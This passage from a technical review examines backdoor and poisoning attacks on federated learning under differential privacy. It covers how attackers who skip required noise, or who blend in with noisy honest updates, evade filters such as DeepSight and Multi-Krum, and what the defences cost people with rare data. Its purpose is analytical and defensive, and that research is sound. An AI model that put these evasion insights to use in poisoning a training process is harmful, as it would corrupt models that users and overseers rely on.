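Razmi and colleagues varied the clipping bound while keeping the noise multiplier at 5.6. This leaves ε unchanged, because DP-SGD scales its noise to the bound. Attack success still changed considerably, in a pattern that depended on the optimiser and the learning rate. With a small learning rate, a tight bound and heavy noise, the model seemed to learn little about ordinary pictures but still learned the patch. The researchers suspect this happened because the patch was striking and repetitive.

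Xie and colleagues found something similar for certificates when they compared four ways of clipping client updates at the same client-level ε. Clipping the whole update to a fixed length gave certificates against the most attackers on MNIST, while setting the bound at the median length of the clients' updates did best on CIFAR-10 and tweets. The clipping method affects the model's confidence, which changes the certificate.

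PATE is an even clearer case of protection without a small ε. It splits the private data among many separately trained models, called teachers, which vote on the labels of a public set of pictures. PATE adds noise to the votes and trains a student model, the only model released, on the resulting labels.

With 200 teachers and 40,000 private pictures, each teacher is trained on about 200 pictures, few of them poisoned. Teachers often label a picture with the patch differently, so a threshold that discards pictures without enough agreement removes many of the poisoned ones. Razmi and colleagues got their best results with this threshold when they added no noise, but without noise PATE has no privacy guarantee. Adding noise reduced accuracy sharply, and even a high noise level lowered ε only to about 4.

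### Clients that skip the noise

Local DP can work, but it depends on malicious clients adding the noise they are supposed to add. On EMNIST, Naseri and colleagues found that local DP at ε = 3 reduced attack success from 88% to 10%. The paper reports clean accuracy for this setting as 62% in the main comparison and 69% in a comparison of ε = 3 with ε = 7.5. Both are well below the 78% under central DP, though central DP's ε is defined per client rather than per record.

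The defence also partly worked against many attackers. When 30 of 100 clients were malicious and all clients added noise, attack success fell from 97% to 35%, and clean accuracy was about 70%.

When only the honest clients added noise, local DP strengthened the attack. Naseri and colleagues explain that private training restricts the solutions an honest client can reach, so a client that trains without it has more influence on the combined model. Suppose nine honest clients would each move a certain weight by 1 against the backdoor, and one attacker moves it by 6 in favour. The net change is 3 against the backdoor. If private training halves the honest contributions to a total of 4.5, the net change becomes 1.5 in favour.

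This effect may be smaller for an edge-case backdoor, because honest clients without the rare inputs already do little to oppose it. The attacker would still benefit from sending an update without noise.

Li and colleagues measured attack success on MNIST at ε = 1, with six malicious clients among the 30 in each round. It was 77.3% when the attackers added noise and 99.7% when they didn't. Adding noise reduced attack success by far less than in the EMNIST experiment.

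The number of poisoned images probably explains much of this. An MNIST client held about 500 images on average, and half of a malicious client's images were poisoned. If all 250 poisoned gradients pointed the same way, they could shift the client's gradient sum by up to 250 clipping bounds. The noise for ε = 1 had a standard deviation of about 45 clipping bounds in any one direction, so the shift in a single step could be more than five times the noise's standard deviation.

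Heavy local noise can also make it easier to sabotage a model outright. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) examines attacks that raise the overall error rate on ordinary inputs, so its results don't directly apply to backdoors. At ε = 0.75, attackers who controlled 5% to 10% of clients were highly effective against two local methods, even when the server used robust aggregation. With a third method, a larger ε made the model more robust, although the privacy guarantee alone would suggest the opposite. A likely reason is that less noise leaves more of the honest clients' signal.

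### Noise that hides malicious updates

Local noise can also interfere with the filters that servers use to find malicious updates. Li and colleagues compared pairs of updates with and without this noise. Without it, two attackers' updates were close together and pointed in similar directions, while an attacker's update and an honest one differed more. When every participant added noise, all pairs were far apart and their directions looked unrelated.

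The noise can make up most of the distance between updates without disabling the backdoor. For a hypothetical network with 100,000 parameters, noise with a standard deviation of 45 clipping bounds per parameter has a total length of about 14,000 clipping bounds, while the gradients of a client with 500 pictures can add up to at most 500. A filter that measures overall distance therefore measures almost only noise. The poisoned gradients, however, consistently point in one direction, where the noise is only about 45 and partly cancels out over many clients and rounds.

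DeepSight, the filter that looks for signs of what data a client used, shows the effect on MNIST at ε = 5. When the attackers skipped the noise that the privacy rule requires, DeepSight kept 4% of their updates and all of the honest ones, and the backdoor succeeded 10.7% of the time. When the attackers added the noise, DeepSight kept every update, and the backdoor succeeded 95.6% of the time.

Noise did not help attackers against every filter. In the same setting, Multi-Krum kept 98% of the malicious updates without noise but only 36% with it. Multi-Krum selects updates that are close to others, and noise pushes honest updates apart. If the noise dominates, two noisy updates are about 1.4 times as far from each other as a noisy update is from a noise-free one, so attackers who skip the noise look like the most typical clients.

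FreqFed behaved like Multi-Krum at ε = 5, keeping 98% of the attackers' updates without noise and 7% with noise. At ε = 1, the heavier noise made malicious and honest updates harder to separate, and FreqFed kept 42% of the noisy malicious updates and 56% of the honest ones.

A coordinated attack by Li and colleagues succeeded 90.3% of the time on average across their datasets and six filters.

The paper also tests adding noise at the server on top of the clients' noise. On MNIST, the strictest budget reported, ε ≈ 4.3, cut the coordinated attack's success rate from 99.9% to 42.5%. Clean accuracy fell from 88.2% to 11.2%, about the level of random guessing among ten digits. The paper gives the looser budget as "3.872" and describes its privacy as near-negligible. This is probably a misprint for 3,872, since 3.872 would be stricter than 4.3.

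### The edge-case backdoor on tweets

The tests on tweets are the only ones in the table with an established edge-case backdoor. At ε = 1, the backdoor succeeded 98.9% of the time when the attackers added noise and 99.7% when they skipped it. Loosening the budget to ε = 10 hardly changed these rates. At ε = 5, with only two malicious clients among 30, the backdoor still succeeded 93.2% of the time.

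The models barely worked, which weakens the support these figures seem to give to the claim that edge-case backdoors resist differential privacy. Clean accuracy was about 58% at ε = 1 and about 60% at ε = 10, on a task with two possible answers where guessing gets about 50% right if both are equally common. Naseri and colleagues got about 80% accuracy without a defence on tweets from the same collection, using a different network.

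A high attack success rate can come from a model that has failed to learn its task. In an extreme example, Li and colleagues' MNIST model at ε = 0.5 had an attack success rate of 99.96% and a clean accuracy of 11.35%. Ones make up exactly 11.35% of MNIST's test set, so the model was probably classifying nearly every digit as a one. If the attacker's label was "1", a model trained without the attack that did the same would have just as high a success rate.

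For the tweets, the results tables don't give the success rate of a model trained without attackers. The results with the FLAME filter are a rough substitute, because FLAME kept only about 1% of the malicious updates. With this filter, the model still labelled 62% of the triggering tweets as the attacker wanted at ε = 1, and 42% at ε = 5. A private model trained without attackers might therefore give the attacker's label around half the time, which is close to chance. Full participation by the attackers raised the rate to about 99%, so the backdoor probably had a large effect, but on a model that could barely classify these tweets.

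This test also used far too much poisoned data for any useful guarantee to apply. A fifth of the participating clients were malicious, and half of each malicious client's data was poisoned, so about a tenth of all the training data was poisoned, or roughly 6,400 of 64,000 tweets. The original training set of Lanthimos tweets had only 200, so many of the poisoned records may have been repeats.

The masking effect was largely absent here. FLAME kept about 1% of the malicious updates whether or not the attackers added noise, and Multi-Krum kept about 97% either way. Li and colleagues didn't report results for an artificial trigger on the same tweets, so the experiment can't show whether a rare natural trigger resists noise better. The MNIST backdoor was less successful at ε = 1, but the data and the network were different too.

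### The missing client-level test

No published work appears to test natural edge-case sets, such as the Southwest aircraft, under client-level DP across a range of ε. Such a test would bear most directly on the claim that edge-case backdoors bypass differential privacy.

Several studies come close to testing edge-case backdoors under a computed privacy budget. Wang and colleagues tested edge-case inputs against weak DP but did not report an ε. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested natural sentences against client-level clipping and noise, also without reporting an ε. Xie and colleagues varied a client-level ε, but their attacks placed a triangle in the corner of the picture or swapped the labels of whole classes. Li and colleagues leave testing their attack under local client-level DP to future work.

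The red-car experiment is the nearest substitute, with two client-level budgets and a natural trigger. To settle the question for edge cases, an experiment would need to use inputs of known rarity and have the server choose clients at random, so that the calculated ε applied to the attackers. It would also need an added trigger for comparison, a run with clipping but no noise, and a private model trained without attackers and tested on the same rare inputs.

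## What the defences cost people with rare data

A defence that keeps a model from learning that Southwest aircraft are trucks may also keep it from learning true things about rare inputs. Wang and colleagues see this as a fairness problem, because the errors would fall on people whose handwriting, clothing or language is uncommon in the training data. One can set out the argument in four steps:

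1. A model has to learn rare cases from few examples.
2. Differential privacy and distance-based filters limit what a few examples can teach it.
3. These defences can't tell a correct rare example from a poisoned one.
4. A defence that stops an edge-case backdoor therefore also stops correct learning about rare cases.

The argument is weakest where a model can get a rare case right without having seen any examples of it.

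### Learning from a single example

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a theoretical reason why rare examples matter. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. If the distribution is long-tailed, a few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so a training set contains many examples that are the only one of their kind. A model may have to memorise the labels of these examples. Feldman measures how far it memorises the label y of an example x as

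Pr[model trained with the example answers y on x] − Pr[model trained without it answers y on x].

Suppose a model trains on 10,000 pictures drawn from a population that includes 1,000 rare kinds, each making up one in 10,000 pictures, and 10,000 very rare kinds, each making up one in a million. On average, about 370 of the rare kinds and 100 of the very rare kinds will appear exactly once in the training set. By memorising the labels of these 470 pictures, the model learns to recognise about 3.7% of future pictures. Almost all of this benefit comes from the rare kinds, since the 100 very rare kinds make up only 0.01% of future pictures. But nothing about a single picture shows how common its kind is, so the model can get the benefit only by memorising both sorts.

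Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten classes, the lowest possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these single examples has an error rate about seven percentage points higher.

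Later experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang support the theory. Removing memorised examples from the training set lowered accuracy significantly, and some memorised pictures each helped the model mainly with one similar-looking test picture. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, suggesting that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. However, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

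The theory also assumes that the model can't infer the label from the rest of its data. This is doubtful for a Southwest aircraft, which has wings and a fuselage like any other. The Swedish sevens fit the assumption better, because a network trained on MNIST often misclassifies them and would need correctly labelled examples to improve.

### How privacy affects small groups

Differential privacy directly limits memorisation. Suppose an example is one of a kind and its label could equally well be any of ten classes. Feldman proves that a model trained with a privacy budget of ε gives the observed label with probability at most e^ε/10, ignoring δ. At ε = 1, this limit is 27%, even if the label is correct. With two examples of the same kind it rises to 74%, and with three it exceeds 100% and so has no effect. The same factor, e^ε, prevents one poisoned unit from raising a backdoor's chance from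 1% to more than 2.7% at ε = 1.

Limiting memorisation can lower accuracy more for smaller groups. Feldman compares two groups, each with 5,000 subpopulations. The larger group supplies 50,000 training examples and the smaller one 10,000. At ε ≈ 1.8, limited memorisation lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points for the larger group and about 3.5 points for the smaller one.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) measured much larger differences. They cut the number of eights in MNIST's training data from 5,851 to 500. Without differential privacy, a small network still got 97% of eights and 99% of twos right. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it got 98% of twos right but only 77% of eights.

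A group of 256 training examples contained only two or three images of the digit 8, so each one mattered. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for eights had a length of 12, compared with less than 3 for the common digits. A clipping bound of 1 therefore shrank the gradients for eights more. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on eights only to 93%, so most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise.

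The privacy guarantee doesn't require such a large loss. At ε = 6.23, it allows a single example to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 500, which is loose enough for a model to learn from 500 eights. The loss comes from how DP-SGD achieves the guarantee, so other private methods might do better. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a review of fairness and privacy research, reports that PATE, the method based on voting teachers, has a less unequal effect than DP-SGD at similar privacy levels.

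Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in other data. A classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces when trained with differential privacy. Another model classified the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. To make the task easier, they added an emoji to 90% of tweets, with a different emoji for each combination of dialect and sentiment. The private models classified the Standard American English tweets almost perfectly but did much worse on the African-American English ones.

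Each emoji for the smaller group appeared in only about 450 tweets, so it resembled a backdoor trigger with a correct label. DP-SGD also partly suppressed the trigger "cf", which Waheed and colleagues inserted into 673 film reviews. The models and privacy budgets differ too much for a direct comparison, but in both cases private training weakened the link between a rare marker and its label.

### Exceptions and newer theory

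Small groups don't always lose the most accuracy. In a test on photographs of plants and animals, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private model did well on reptiles even though they were relatively rare in the training data. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that on two datasets about people, Adult and Dutch, the minority group didn't always lose more accuracy. In one case men lost more, although the non-private model was less accurate for women.

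In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's federated experiment, a next-word model trained with clipping and noise was less accurate for people who used 500 to 1,000 different words, about as accurate for people with large vocabularies, and much more accurate for people with extremely small ones. The experiment was closer to a test of weak DP, because its noise level was only 0.01 (with 100 clients per round, a clipping bound of 10 and noise of 0.001). That is lower than the highest level in the weak DP test on Southwest aircraft.

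Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer a theory that could explain some of these exceptions. They study a small image network in which each class has a common feature and a rare one. Part of their upper limit on the error for a feature, the part due to privacy noise, is proportional to

1 / (Λ · γ · F).

γ is the share of training examples with the feature, F is the feature's strength divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and Λ describes how much of the gradient remains after clipping. If two features are equally strong, one found in 1% of the data has a limit ten times as high as one found in 10%. A strong feature can partly make up for a small share, which may be why the reptiles did well.

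Noise can therefore harm unusual members of a class more than typical ones, even when the class is large. Southwest aircraft are unusual members of the "airplane" class. However, Xu and Chen assume that rare and common features have nothing in common, so in their model a network would learn nothing about Southwest aircraft from ordinary ones. Their theory therefore probably overstates the harm to Southwest aircraft.

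### The Southwest and WOW experiments

To test the harm to honest clients, Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly. In their weak DP test, the noise that weakened the backdoor also reduced the share of Southwest aircraft that the model labelled "airplane", and by more than it reduced overall accuracy.

If the model classified fewer Southwest aircraft as trucks and also fewer as airplanes, it must have put more of them in other classes, so the noise did more than remove the attacker's label. The experiment had no comparison run without the ten honest clients' pictures, so it doesn't show how much of the correct learning came from those pictures and how much from ordinary aircraft.

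With the pictures divided in the same way, Krum never selected an update from any of the ten honest clients. Multi-Krum selected some, but only in rounds where several of these clients took part, because it discards too few updates per round to reject all of theirs.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave about 90 honest clients random shares of CIFAR-10. One of these clients also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of aircraft from the airline WOW. An attacker with mislabelled Southwest pictures took part for 50 rounds in a row. The Krum defence rejected both the attacker and the client with the WOW pictures. This kept the backdoor's success rate low, but the model classified WOW aircraft poorly. Without a defence, the model performed more equally across clients, but it learned the backdoor.

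They measured equality with the accuracy parity ratio,

accuracy for the worst-off client / accuracy for the best-off client,

which is 1 if the model is equally accurate on every client's data and 0 if it gets everything wrong for at least one client. For example, suppose the model is 80% accurate on ordinary pictures and 10% accurate on WOW aircraft. The client with 588 WOW pictures and about 550 ordinary ones gets an accuracy of 44%, so the ratio is about 0.55. Average accuracy over everyone's pictures falls by less than one percentage point, which would be easy to miss.

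The WOW result is only limited evidence against distance filters in general. Krum keeps one update per round, so even an ordinary client among about 90 would have had a better than even chance of never being selected in 50 rounds. Excluding an ordinary client would have mattered less, however, because others had similar data, whereas only one client had WOW pictures. That client also had about twice as much data as the others and so trained for about twice as many steps, which could have made its update stand out regardless of what the pictures showed. Giving it 588 ordinary pictures in place of the WOW ones would have tested this.

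### Telling correct examples from poisoned ones

Differential privacy treats correct and poisoned examples alike, because its guarantee covers every possible unit of data. Inspecting the examples may not help much in telling them apart either. According to *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (2023), mislabelled examples and useful rare ones both strongly influence the model's answers on those same examples. Only the useful ones also help the model get some other input right. To measure this, a defender needs correctly labelled test pictures of the same rare kind, and so has to know in advance which rare cases to check.

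A defence that cannot tell an honest client from an attacker can still affect them differently. If the model already recognises a Southwest aircraft as an aircraft, the correct label produces a small gradient that clipping hardly changes. The attacker's label, "truck", produces a large gradient that clipping shortens, so clipping harms the attacker more than the honest client. This advantage disappears when the model reads a Swedish seven as a "1", because the correct label then produces the large gradient and the attacker's label agrees with the model's existing mistake.

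The conflict between security and fairness is therefore sharpest for people whose data the model already handles badly.

### Records that privacy and poisoning both damage

Waheed and colleagues cite Oprea and Jagielski's finding that private models can be more vulnerable to poisoning than undefended ones, because privacy and poisoning reduce accuracy on the same records. Oprea and Jagielski studied logistic regression on simple two-dimensional data and on MNIST images of threes and fives. They made the training private with objective perturbation, which adds noise to the function that training minimises. The attacker picked one test example at a time and replaced five training records with mislabelled copies of it.

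They compared the model's loss, a measure of error, on the attacked example:

vulnerability = (private model's loss after poisoning − ordinary model's loss before poisoning) / (ordinary model's loss after poisoning − ordinary model's loss before poisoning).

A value of 0 means the defence undoes the attack completely, and 1 means it is no better than no defence. On MNIST, the median was about 9 at ε = 2, 17 at ε = 1 and 27 at ε = 0.5, so stronger privacy made the result worse.

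However, this measure also counts errors that privacy causes without any attack. Suppose poisoning raises the ordinary model's loss from 0.1 to 0.2 and the private model's loss from 1.0 to 1.05. The vulnerability is (1.05 − 0.1)/(0.2 − 0.1) = 9.5, even though the attack had half as much effect on the private model. Oprea and Jagielski accept that poisoning may make little difference between two private models, but they argue that a wrong answer is equally wrong whether privacy or poisoning causes it.

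They also checked whether the two kinds of damage fall on the same examples. For 100 test examples, they compared the error that one poisoned record caused with the share of private models that classified the example correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the two-dimensional data and −0.83 on MNIST, so the examples that were easier to poison also tended to be misclassified by more of the private models. This supports the idea that some records are fragile in both respects. It doesn't show that those records were rare, since an example near the boundary between threes and fives could be fragile without being rare.

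Clipping alone did less damage. With a bound of 0.2, it lowered overall accuracy only from 95.7% to 94.7%, and the median vulnerability was 0.24. But it reduced vulnerability for only 60% of the attacked examples, and a tighter bound of 0.05 raised the median vulnerability to 5.67.

Waheed and colleagues' results with a large language model look more favourable to privacy, since DP-SGD nearly eliminated a backdoor planted with 67 records. They argue that the size and direction of the effect depend on the model, the attack and the budget. However, they measured accuracy only over the whole set of test reviews, so the loss of up to 7.6 points at ε = 1 could have fallen mainly on unusual reviews.

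### Pretraining, more examples and larger groups

Public pretraining could reduce the loss of accuracy, because a model that has already learned about a rare case from public data doesn't need to learn it from private data. Xu and Chen cite work in which it improved the accuracy of private models by 30%. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had pretrained their face and species classifiers on ImageNet, and the losses were still unequal. Xu and Chen's analysis suggests that pretraining helps less when the public and private data differ more. Pretraining would probably help more with Southwest aircraft, which appear in many public photographs, than with old Swedish handwriting.

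Another remedy is to collect more correctly labelled examples of rare cases, which would also counteract the attacker's labels. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that repeating the existing examples or giving them more weight can't be combined directly with DP-SGD, because the privacy calculation then no longer holds. Under client-level DP, the new examples should come from different people, because all of one client's pictures count as a single unit.

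Some researchers have proposed separate clipping bounds for different groups, so that the gradients of a disadvantaged group count for more. This requires knowing who belongs to which group. It could also help an attacker, whose mislabelled pictures of Southwest planes would get the same higher bound as correctly labelled ones.

Using more clients per round reduces the noise needed for a given level of privacy. With a clipping bound of 10 and a noise level of 1, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.1 for 100 clients and 0.002 for 5,000. One client's maximum effect on the average shrinks by the same factor, so someone with unique data has no more influence relative to the noise than before. But if 1% of clients have the same kind of rare data, their number grows from one to 50. Together they can still shift the average by up to 0.1, which is 50 times the standard deviation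 of the noise with 5,000 clients.

The same calculation applies to attackers who control 1% of the clients. Larger groups therefore favour honest people with rare data only if the number of those people grows with the system and the number of clients the attacker controls doesn't.
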